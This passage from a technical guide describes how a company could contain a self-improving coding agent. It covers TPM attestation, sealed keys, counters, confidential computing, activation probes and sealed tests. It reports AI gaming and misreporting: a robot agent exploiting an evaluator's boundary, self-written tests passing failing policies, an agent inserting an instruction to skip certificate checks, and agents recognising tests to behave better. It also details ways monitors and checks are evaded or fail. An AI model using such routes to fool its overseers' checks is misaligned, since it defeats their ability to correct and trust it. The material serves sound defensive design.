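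A verifier that works from hashes needs the hash of every approved release, which is hard to maintain when firmware and software come from many suppliers. Recording who signed the code is easier to maintain, but trustworthy suppliers sometimes sign code with security flaws. The Trusted Computing Group notes that revoking a particular release often requires recording both its hash and its signer.

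### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets another machine check these measurements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, defines the roles in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An *attester* produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* checks the evidence against a policy, and a *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

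In the example, the attester is the machine that runs the comparator. The verifier is a small server that the agent cannot reach, and the relying party is the repository that receives the agent's repairs. They work together as follows:

1. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs a *quote*, which contains the nonce and a hash of the selected registers.
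3. The machine returns the quote, the register values and the log of measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares each entry with its list of approved measurements.
5. If everything matches, the repository accepts the agent's repairs for the next hour.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, someone who altered the comparator today could send yesterday's quote, which has a genuine signature and the approved value. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, allows either the verifier or the relying party to check the nonce. In either case, the agent must not be able to choose or predict the nonce, because it could then collect a quote while the machine was sound and send it later.

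An agent that can send commands to the TPM might ask it to sign a made-up quote. The specification prevents this by restricting the attestation key. Every statement the TPM generates about itself begins with a special value, and the TPM will not use this key to sign outside data that begins with that value.

The quote also has to come from the right machine. A different, uncompromised machine could produce a quote with a valid signature, the right nonce and approved measurements, so the verifier needs to know which TPM belongs to which machine. A certificate from the computer's manufacturer can establish this.

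The quote describes the machine at one moment. If someone alters the software a minute after the check, the repository keeps accepting repairs for another 59 minutes. The company can check more than once an hour, but each extra check is another chance for a network fault to stop the agent's work.

### Keys that work only in an approved state

Attestation needs a reachable verifier and a relying party that acts on the result. A *sealed key* (unrelated to the sealed test) can enforce a condition locally, because the TPM will use the key only while chosen registers hold chosen values.

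Suppose the supervisor signs the agent's publishing passes with a key sealed to the register value 497. If someone changes the comparator, the register ends at 849 after the next restart. The TPM then blocks use of the key, so the agent gets no more passes, even if nobody reads a report.

A routine operating system update also changes the register's value. Before installing one, staff have to calculate the new value and seal a copy of the key to it. They also need a way to recover if they get the calculation wrong. A spare unsealed copy would work, but anyone who obtained it could publish without the comparator, so the inventory of ways to defeat the check should include it.

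Sealing, like measured boot, misses attacks after start-up, because they leave the register at 497 and the key available. If the machine needs the key only while starting, the supervisor can extend the register again after using the key. The register then no longer matches the value the key was sealed to, and no software can restore that value without a restart.

### Counters that stop an old record from returning

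Each amendment contains the hash of the record it replaces, which stops anyone from resubmitting an old amendment. However, someone could still restore an old copy of the record itself. For example, after record 9 withdraws permission to use the database tool, they could put back record 8, which allowed it.

A *monotonic counter* is a number in the TPM that can only rise. The company includes a number in each record before the key holders sign it, and the supervisor loads only the record whose number equals the counter. To put record 9 into force, the amendment procedure saves it beside record 8 and then raises the counter from 8 to 9. If the power fails during this procedure, the supervisor loads record 8 if the counter is still at 8, and record 9 if it has risen. Restoring record 8 later has no effect, because its number no longer matches the counter.

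The supervisor would normally read the counter, but the TPM can sign the reading, so an outside verifier does not have to trust the supervisor's report.

Only the amendment procedure should be able to raise the counter. If the agent raised it to 10, no record would match and the agent would halt. This fails closed, but it would give the agent a way to cause an outage.

Deletion is a greater danger, since a counter that someone deletes and recreates may not protect the current record. Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, clearing the TPM's owner also removes any counter created under the owner's authority. A counter can instead have a deletion rule that nobody can satisfy. Creating such a counter requires the authority of the platform's firmware, so the company should arrange this when it sets up the machine.

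Some TPM counters keep their latest value in volatile memory, which allows frequent updates without wearing out the permanent storage. After a sudden loss of power, such a counter jumps to the highest value it could have reached, from 95,137 to 98,303 in the specification's example. The counter never falls, but no record would match it after the jump. Since amendments are rare, an ordinary counter that saves every change suits the record better.

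The TPM also has a clock that could help enforce the 8-hour limit. Software can set it forward but not back, unless the TPM changes owner. However, someone who controls the power can keep the clock from advancing much by switching the machine on only briefly. The specification suggests adding a limit on restarts, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two restarts.

### Enclaves and confidential computing in 2026

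An *enclave* is a protected area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A *confidential virtual machine* similarly isolates a whole simulated computer. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never holds. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch.

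Large AI models run mainly on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor covers only part of the system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's main memory or on the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA added encryption for both in the next generation, Blackwell.

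On a Blackwell system, the verifier checks a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a report from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after both pass. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the GPU proves its identity. NVIDIA builds a unique secret into each GPU, which combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA.

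The machine's owner still keeps some control. In the Blackwell B300 systems that *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines, the host starts the confidential virtual machines, assigns devices to them, and runs the control software for the shared links between GPUs. The customer can verify that protection is on and that the links appear healthy, but the host can shut everything down.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a full rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and NVIDIA describes this as its third generation of confidential computing. Neither description is based on independent tests. The Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme lists an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of processors and switches as a single system. If the verifier's list omitted one of those devices, a valid report from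 all the others would not reveal the omission.

These products mainly protect a customer's software from whoever owns the machine. The company in the example is instead guarding against its own agent, so it should put the comparator inside the protected area and leave the agent outside. If both ran in the same confidential virtual machine, the encryption would not separate them. If only the agent ran there, staff would find it harder to inspect the agent's memory, and the comparator would be no safer.

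### Known weaknesses

Researchers reported several ways to defeat these protections in 2025 and 2026:

- TEE.fail exposed secrets in protected memory, including a key that Intel TDX attestation depends on, and required physical access to the machine.
- Battering RAM also exposed secrets in protected memory and required physical access.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) recovered the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, using software alone.

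AMD has introduced fixes for some of the memory weaknesses, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changing the processor's encryption hardware, and that waiting for a robust fix is not realistic as of 2026. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the technology for protecting academic integrity. It notes that Intel and AMD have published mitigations for known variants of the problems it lists, but accepts that undiscovered flaws may remain.

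Leaking an attestation key is worse than leaking the contents of one enclave, because anyone who has the key can sign a false statement that approved software is running. The verifier cannot tell from the signature that the statement is false.

The coding agent cannot attach a device to a circuit board, so the physical attacks are mainly a concern if staff or outsiders can reach the machine, or if the agent can persuade somebody to help. An agent could more plausibly attempt an attack that needs only software, which is a good reason not to run an agent with a command shell on the same processor as the enclave that holds its comparator.

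Some proposals address physical attacks by providing evidence about who holds the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is meant to assure users that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* adds an endorsement from an organisation. Either would help if the main concern is that the machine's location is unknown, but neither fixes the processor's vulnerability to these attacks.

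### Choosing where the comparator runs

A separate process already keeps the agent's ordinary permissions away from the comparator. Hardware isolation matters if the agent gets past the operating system.

| Place | What keeps the agent out | What can still defeat it | What it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An enclave on the agent's machine | The processor keeps the operating system out of the comparator's memory. | A flaw in the processor or its firmware, or a host that refuses to run the enclave | A comparator on a rented machine whose owner the company doesn't want to rely on |
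| A separate chip in the agent's machine | The chip has its own memory and accepts only certain commands. | A flaw in how the chip handles those commands, or physical access to the board | Keys, registers, counters and perhaps a very small comparator |
| A separate machine | The agent shares no processor or memory with the comparator. | Shared administrators or passwords, or an attack over the network | The full comparator and the sealed test |

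A TPM carries out only the commands in its specification, so it cannot run the comparator. A programmable security chip might be able to perform the comparator's four comparisons, but it could not run 400 test items on a large model. It would have to accept the score from another computer, which would need protection too.

Buyers may get a TPM that isn't a separate chip, because the Trusted Computing Group also allows one that runs as code in a special mode on the main processor. The hardware keeps other software out of this TPM's memory, but the TPM and that software share a processor, so a processor flaw could affect both.

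For the coding agent, a separate machine with its own TPM is probably the best choice. It isolates the comparator from the agent most strongly, and the TPM adds measured boot, sealed keys and a counter. If the company rents that machine from a cloud provider, running the comparator in a confidential virtual machine there would also partly protect it from the provider's own software.

### What a valid quote leaves open

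Attestation identifies the code that a machine loaded but cannot show that the code is correct. Suppose the comparator has a bug that treats a missing test score as a pass, and staff missed the bug when they approved the program. The program's hash is on the verifier's list, so every quote will be valid, but the comparator will report "inside" whenever the test runner crashes.

Attestation also cannot show that the inputs are true. The company can attest the test runner too, but an approved runner may still have tested the wrong adapter.

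A sound verdict can also be ignored. The comparator might report "outside" every hour while an old script publishes the agent's repairs using a password that people forgot about. In the IETF's terms, the relying party makes the decision, and this script reaches a relying party that doesn't require evidence.

The company can narrow these gaps by having the comparator sign each verdict with a sealed key. The signed verdict would include the record's number, the hash of the tested version, the time of the test and the verifier's nonce. The repository could then reject a verdict about another adapter or one issued under an old record. A signed score could still be wrong, and the signature would protect only the services that check it.

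### Hashing a system that keeps changing

A hash exposes any change to a program, so the record can include a hash of the agent's base weights, which the company intends to keep fixed. This method does not work for weights that the agent has permission to change.

Suppose the adapter contains 50 million numbers. Whether the agent changes one of them slightly or retrains them all, about half of the 256 bits in the file's SHA-256 hash will change. The comparator can detect that the files differ, but not whether the difference is small or large, harmless or dangerous. Even saving the same numbers in a different order would produce a mismatch.

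A fixed hash would soon raise too many alarms to manage. Suppose an agent changed its adapter 202 times in a month, about as often as Razzhigaev and colleagues' agent Hope changed itself, and only two changes were harmful. The hash would stop the agent all 202 times without distinguishing the harmful changes from the harmless ones.

A matching hash can also mislead. Shao and colleagues found that new notes in memory can change an agent's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

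For the adapter, the company should therefore use the hash only to identify the version that passed the sealed test, as the supervisor already does. The hash changes with every version, but this causes no alarm because the record does not specify the hash in advance.

A TPM register can also keep a history of what the agent has used. Before loading an adapter, the supervisor extends a second register with the adapter's hash. If the agent uses versions 31, 32 and 33 in one session, the register starts at 0 and ends at

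H(H(H(0 ‖ h₃₁) ‖ h₃₂) ‖ h₃₃)

where h₃₁ is the hash of version 31, and so on. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that every version on the list had passed the sealed test. The agent cannot remove version 32 from the history afterwards, even if it gains control of the log. But an adapter that reaches the GPU without going through the supervisor leaves no entry in the register.

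## Measuring the present state without trusting the system's report

A signed verdict identifies the program that reached it, but even an approved program can reach the wrong verdict if it compares the wrong values. Suppose the coding agent now has 13 tools, has worked for 9 hours and would score 350 on the sealed test. The comparator runs unaltered on its own machine and loads the correct record, but it reads the agent's current values from a status file that the agent's scaffold writes. The file lists 12 tools, 8 hours and 388 passes, so the comparator wrongly returns "inside" even though it makes every comparison correctly.

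The comparator computes a verdict C(m, r) from the measurements m and the record r. Protecting C and r stops the agent from changing how the verdict depends on m. But an agent that can set m can always pick values that r allows, and the verdict then carries no information about the agent's true state. The company can limit this input tampering by taking each measurement from the source that the agent can influence least.

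An agent can also shape a measurement without falsifying anything. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies of self-improving systems. In one study, a robot system accepted a new skill only if the skill passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. The evaluator for reaching movements used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. The agent never succeeded at the target task in 123 rounds.

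### What the system can influence

The table lists five kinds of measurement, starting with the one the agent can influence least. It assumes a protected program takes each measurement. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

| Measurement | How the agent can still influence it | What it leaves unmeasured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File hashes | The agent chooses what its adapter contains, but cannot find a different file with the same hash. | How the file makes the agent behave |
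| Tool permissions | The agent can combine permitted tools in unexpected ways, or ask another agent to use a tool it lacks. | What the agent does with its tools |
| Resource use | The agent can spread work over several sessions or move it to another machine. | Whether the work did harm |
| Behaviour on tests | The agent produces every answer, and may answer differently if it recognises a test. | Behaviour in situations that the items omit |
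| Internal activations | Any change to the agent's weights can alter them. | Whether a reading still means what it meant at validation |

The measurements that the system can influence least also reveal the least about its alignment, so the company needs to combine several kinds. For instance, the supervisor's hash check and tool list identify which version of the system produced each test score and what permissions it had.

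The agent has to read each test item to answer it, so it could save the items to its memory and train its next adapter on them. To prevent this, the test runner should use an isolated copy of the agent and delete that copy's notes and logs afterwards.

The grader can also be a source of error, particularly if it is a language model. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while hidden checks against exact answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. If two graders share a bias, the second will overstate an improvement by

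λ × (bias at the end − bias at the start)

where λ is the extent to which they share it. Suppose the judge that guides the agent's changes overrates the original version by 2 points and the latest by 10. If λ is 0.5, the second grader overstates the improvement by 4 points, however carefully the company hides the items.

Programs that execute an answer and check the result avoid some of these errors, but they can contain loopholes. In *Infinity Machine*, 39 runs appeared to beat the version they started from, but in eight of them some or all of the gain came from a scorer that the developers later fixed. So the company should test each grader on answers whose correct grades staff already know, including recent answers from the agent.

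### Why readings of activations change meaning

Some developers monitor a model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier that can, for example, pick out harmful requests. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results, and raises a flag if the total reaches a threshold. The probe may reveal something the model's output conceals. But when the agent retrains its adapter, its activations change while the probe's weights and threshold stay the same.

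Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two small models and measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Storing the model's weights at lower precision cut AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Adding trained adapters, which the coding agent does routinely, did so in 43–54%. The effect also varied with the probe's task: across all the updates, AUC fell that much in 57% of cases for probes for private information and in 8% for probes for refusals.

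New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The models usually still contained the information but represented it differently, so the old probes combined the numbers in the wrong proportions.

A probe can become unusable even if its AUC is stable, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced each model with a publicly released update. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 main comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

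A uniform shift in scores can push many more harmless prompts above the threshold without changing AUC. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations takes the share above the threshold from 1% to about 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and so does AUC.

Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. This doesn't correct missed detections. If retraining had removed the signal of harm altogether, the reset probe would still flag 1% of harmless prompts and miss nearly all the harmful ones. Staff also need stored harmful prompts to check what the probe detects, and must repeat both steps after every change to the adapter. For an agent that retrains often, a probe is probably better as an early warning than as an entry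 in the envelope record.

### Agents that write their own tests

An agent knows what it has changed, so a company might let it maintain its own tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined this arrangement with seven language models and five Atari games. Each model started with a weak game-playing program, called a policy, and a set of tests for it, and could rewrite both over ten rounds. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1. A hidden evaluation then ran the final policy for 30 episodes under changed conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action.

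All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. Yet 15 of the final policies scored below random play, including six that scored −21, the lowest possible score in Pong. GPT-5.5's tests gave its policies a perfect 1.00 on all five games, although they scored −21 on Pong and 0 on Seaquest.

The changed conditions may explain part of this gap, since a policy could work in the ordinary game and do worse in the altered one. They explain scores below random play less convincingly. Some models never found a useful policy, while others found one and later overwrote it as their tests came to share the new policy's mistakes.

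Guo and colleagues compared six conditions:

| Condition | Rule for changes |
| --- | --- |
| No protection | The system keeps changes without a protective check. |
| Monotone | The agent may edit its tests only to strengthen them. |
| Discriminative | The policy must beat a trivial baseline in a check that the agent writes. |
| Self-test gate | The agent's own tests decide, and the system keeps the last accepted policy and tests after a rejection. |
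| SEAL | A hidden audit compares the new policy with the current one, and the agent learns only whether it passed. |
| Leaky anchor | The same audit decides, but the agent also learns the audit scores. |

SEAL stands for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, where "exogenous" means that the audit comes from outside the agent. The audit plays hidden games with both policies. If b is the current policy's score and c is the new one's, SEAL accepts the new policy when

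c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

The term after the minus sign allows for small losses and has a fixed minimum δ_min and a part proportional to b. After a rejection, SEAL restores both the old policy and the old tests. The audit and the final evaluation use different games, so the agent cannot use the audit's verdicts to tune its changes to the final evaluation.

The table shows the average final scores on Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5.

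| Model | No protection | Monotone | Discriminative | Self-test gate | SEAL | Leaky anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
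| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL did better than no protection for all six models. The monotone and discriminative rules each did worse than no protection for four of them. An agent can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong situations, and a policy can beat a trivial baseline after losing most of its skill.

The number of proposed changes varied between these runs, so SEAL might have gained from extra search. In a smaller comparison that used four models and equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. Both gates stopped the agents from overwriting good policies. The average drop from a run's best score to its final score was 6.9 without protection, 0.5 with the self-test gate and 0.4 with SEAL.

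This weakens the case for an outside audit somewhat. Most of the improvement came from keeping the last accepted version, which the self-test gate also did, and the hidden audit added only 1.5 points. In the larger Breakout experiment, though, the self-test gate did worse than no protection for three of the five models that finished.

Revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five of the six models and did not help the sixth. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but its three SEAL runs varied so widely that the size of this drop is very uncertain. Even so, the results support giving the agent only the decision, without the scores.

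A hidden audit can also rank two policies in the wrong order. In one longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted a second policy because it scored 14.2 on the audit, compared with 12.7 for the first. In the final evaluation, the second policy scored 13.8 and the first scored 17.6. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses but left the worse policy in place.

### A limit on evidence that the agent can see

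Guo and colleagues also give a limit for any rule that relies only on evidence visible to the agent. Let α be the chance that the rule rejects a sound change, and β the chance that it accepts a bad one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

P₊ is the probability distribution of the evidence when a change is sound, and P₋ is the distribution when it is bad. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes sound changes from bad ones.

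The rule accepts sound changes with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. Acceptance is an event that depends on the evidence, so the difference between these probabilities, 1 − α − β, cannot exceed TV. Rearranging this gives the limit.

Suppose 95% of sound changes get a high self-score, but so do 75% of bad ones. If a high or low score is the only evidence, the total variation distance (TV) between the two score distributions is 0.2. The rates of rejecting sound changes and accepting bad ones must then add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. A rule that accepts all high-scoring changes and rejects the rest would reject 5% of sound changes and accept 75% of bad ones. A stricter rule could accept fewer bad changes only by rejecting more sound ones.

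Self-written tests can still be useful despite the limit, because TV can be large when the tests are good. But the company cannot measure TV from the agent's evidence alone. It needs outside evidence about which changes were sound, and that evidence is also useful for the decision itself.

### Why the baseline must stay fixed

SEAL compares each candidate with the current version and allows small losses, which can accumulate. If every accepted version is 5% worse than the last, ten acceptances leave

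0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60% of the original performance, although no single comparison found a loss of more than 5%.

The same thing could happen to the coding agent. Suppose the comparator allowed each version 12 fewer passes than the one before. The score could fall from 388 to 376, then to 364, and reach 268, a pass rate of 67%, after ten accepted versions. With the alarm fixed at 376, the comparator would halt the agent at 364.

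Drug regulators call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. Each proposed version lost 2.5 percentage points on one of two measures of accuracy and gained 1.25 on the other. The losses alternated between the two measures, so every two versions lowered both by 1.25 points. Each version looked acceptable beside the last approved one, and a policy that made only that comparison kept approving new versions as both measures fell.

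Comparing each new version only with the original also worked poorly in another simulation, where the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The original had become such a low standard that this policy performed much like approving everything. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

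An envelope record sets minimum standards, so the comparator must always apply the original limits. The company can add a comparison with later versions to protect improvements. For example, if a better agent scores 396, an amendment could raise the alarm threshold from 376 to 384.

Comparing a system with its previous version also misses inherited faults. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another. Some of its benchmark tasks used website certificates that no recognised authority had signed, and the rewriting agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark. Comparing a later version with its parent would not reveal this fault, because both skipped the check.

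*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, even when the scoring method is fixed, accepted updates can raise a time-limited score while true performance falls.

### False alarms and missed declines

The coding agent triggers the alarm if it passes fewer than 376 of its 400 items, which means at least 25 failures. If its true pass rate is 97% and the items are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

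Σ C(400, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00055

where k runs from 25 to 400, and C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items fail. This is about one test in 1,800. The same calculation for other pass rates shows how well the limit detects a decline.

| True pass rate | Chance of an alarm on one test |
| --- | --- |
| 97% | 0.055% |
| 96% | 2.0% |
| 94% | 45% |
| 92% | 92% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

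An agent exactly at the 94% limit does not trigger the alarm more than half the time. Raising the alarm threshold to 380 passes would catch it on 77% of tests, but would also raise the false-alarm rate for a 97% agent to about 1%. Testing after each of the 202 adapter changes a month would then produce two false alarms a month, instead of about one every nine months.

The true rate may not be 97% either, because a score of 388 out of 400 is compatible with a true rate from about 95% to 98%. If the true rate was 96% at validation, an unchanged agent would trigger about four alarms a month under the existing limit. The company can estimate the rate more precisely by testing the validated version several times, on different items, before it sets the limit.

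The items also may not fail independently. If 20 of them test the same permission, a single lapse could cause all 20 to fail and lower the score from 388 to 368, so staff should look at which items failed before deciding how serious an alarm is.

### How sealed tests wear out

The table describes a single test, but an agent that fails can change something and try again. Suppose its true pass rate is 92%, which gives it an 8% chance of passing the test by luck. If it submits ten versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. The company could cut this to about 6% by requiring any version submitted after a rejection to pass two tests with different items.

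Keeping the highest scorer creates a similar illusion. Chen and colleagues analyse a loop in which no change has a real effect, but the system keeps each one that beats the best score so far. After 99 changes, it will have accepted 4.2 on average, and the expected apparent gain is 2.51 standard deviations of the test's random error. On the coding agent's test, one standard deviation is about 3.4 passes, so the agent would appear to gain between eight and nine. They assume independent errors, but real errors on a shared set of items are often correlated.

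Reuse can also lead the agent to a candidate that suits these particular items without being any better at the task, even if the agent learns only "accept" or "reject". Each verdict reveals a little about the items, and the agent bases later changes on earlier verdicts. After 20 verdicts there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible histories, and each could lead to a different candidate.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program for classifying forest cover. The model could propose up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same evaluation set. The researchers then checked each accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. With an evaluation set of 2,000 examples, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by existing selection methods brought no real improvement.

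Their own method, REUSE, accepted none of these, and its final program improved about as much as the best of the others. It returns only the decision and demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. With one candidate per round, the permitted chance of error in round t, after p acceptances, is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

Here α is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) counts the possible histories with p acceptances. If α is 0.05, δ is 0.0125 in round 1 and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in round 50 after five acceptances. If all of δ goes to the acceptance test, a candidate that fails no item its predecessor passed needs seven new passes in round 1 and 42 in round 50.

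The company could use the same accounting to test whether a candidate meets the fixed limit. The guarantee would not hold if the agent learned about the items in any other way, such as from notes that remained after a test. The forest-cover task has little to do with alignment, so the experiment supports the statistical method more than any particular error rate.

Tests may last longer than this accounting suggests. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite studies of public benchmarks that found less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts. The company can measure wear directly by comparing the agent's results on the regular set with its results on a rarely used second set of 400 equally difficult items. If the agent's true pass rate is 97% on both sets, it will pass at least ten more items on the regular set by chance in only about one comparison in 40. A gap that large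 is a good reason to replace the regular items.

New items help less if the agent can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it behaves acceptably on 97% of the items it recognises but only 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the items, its expected score is

400 × (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.80) ≈ 381

which is above the alarm limit, although it misbehaves in a fifth of its real work. As with Ofria's digital organisms, selection alone could produce this behaviour.

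There is little direct evidence of this in self-improving systems, but there are reasons to expect it. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed interested in their scorer, which suggests that they knew they were being evaluated. Shire and Kim also cite research in which fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a trigger by evading monitors it had not encountered in training. A recurring feature of test items, such as an invented customer name or an empty project history, could act as such a trigger.

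The company can make tests harder to recognise by building items from copies of real tasks and running them with the agent's usual tools, notes and delays. Staff can also grade a random sample of real sessions from the supervisor's log. In the example above, they would find about 80 acceptable results in 100 real tasks, compared with the 95 expected from the sealed test. This comparison works only for behaviour that comes up in ordinary work. If customers almost never ask the agent to do something harmful, a sample of 100 sessions may contain no such request, and staff would have to judge how the agent would respond from the sealed items alone.

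## Testing whether the protection holds

A reviewer approving the company's arrangement can't rely on the design documents, because controls often do less than their descriptions imply. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks. Five can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, a second action planned for the same step went ahead during the pause, so a rejection could come too late to stop it. When Khan ran live models on one of the frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the models tended to take such actions one at a time, so anyone who watched only ordinary work would probably have missed the fault.

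The reviewer needs evidence that the arrangement has the three properties of a reference monitor. Exhaustive checking or a proof can show that a small comparator follows its specification. Attempted violations test whether the parts resist tampering. Staff can check whether the comparator always runs by matching the agent's actions against the supervisor's log.

### Checking the comparator completely

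The coding agent's comparator uses four measurements. Each can be within its limit, outside it, missing or out of date. The envelope record can be current, wrongly signed, old or missing. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and only one should produce "inside". A computer can test them all almost instantly. Staff also need to test how the comparator sorts raw values into these categories, using values at the edges: 375 and 376 passes, 12 and 13 tools, and an impossible score of 401 out of 400.

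Khan checked a similar program, SoundGate, this way. SoundGate runs outside the agent and must release each action before the action can take effect. With two agent runs and two actions in each, SoundGate can reach 729 states. Khan tried 20 operations from every state, and all 14,580 results matched a separate model of what the program should do. On a larger set of runs and actions, 12 million random operations also produced no mismatch.

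A clean result is useful only if the test would have caught a fault, so Khan planted five faults in SoundGate. The exhaustive test caught four. The fifth had an effect only when two requests arrived at almost the same moment, and a tool that tries every order of simultaneous steps caught it. The company could similarly change the comparator's alarm from 376 to 340, or make it accept a missing score, and confirm that its tests fail.

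Even small programs need this much care. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes security protocols of only two to five messages in which people kept finding faults years after the protocols were published.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover more cases than any test could run, but only for the code and conditions it describes. Dobrin and Chmiel's safety kernel, which authorises an agent's actions from a separate process, has a proof of one small function. The function belongs to a *circuit breaker* in the client library, which stops sending requests when the kernel keeps failing to respond. The breaker is in one of three states:

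- *closed*, when requests go through as normal
- *open*, when the breaker refuses requests until a waiting period ends
- *half-open*, when it allows a single trial request.

The function receives this state and two yes-or-no facts: whether the waiting period has ended and whether a trial request is already under way. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Dobrin and Chmiel used Kani, a tool that checks Rust code on every possible input, to verify four proof harnesses. Together they show that a request can go through only if the breaker is closed, half-open with no trial under way, or open with the waiting period over. One harness covers this whole statement and the other three cover parts of it. The function must therefore refuse the request in four of the 12 cases, which a person could confirm by hand.

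The production code calls this same function, so the proof applies to the software in use. But passing the breaker only lets the client send its request to the kernel, and the proof does not cover whether the kernel answers correctly. It also assumes that the three inputs, which come from other code, are correct. The developers tested the kernel's signatures, log and policy decisions but did not prove them correct.

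They also proved, in a mathematical model of the checkpoints, that a checkpoint using the fail-closed setting lets an action pass only if the kernel has answered "allow" and no communication error has occurred. This guarantee does not apply to the model's fail-open setting, so a company has to confirm which setting its deployment uses.

The operating-system kernel seL4, which isolates programs from one another, has a much larger proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later proofs cover the compiled program on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years they have found no functional-correctness defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code, but have found small defects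 in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

The company could keep the agent out of the comparator's memory by running the comparator on seL4. The table draws on seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and the developers' description of the proofs.

| Layer | What the proofs cover | What the company still has to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The verified C code does exactly what the specification describes. | About 340 lines of assembly (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly. |
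| Specification | A program cannot change another's data without authorisation. | The company's configuration does not authorise the agent to write to the comparator. |
| Hardware | The proofs assume that it works as the model predicts. | Nobody has tampered with the processor, and no other device can overwrite the kernel's memory. |

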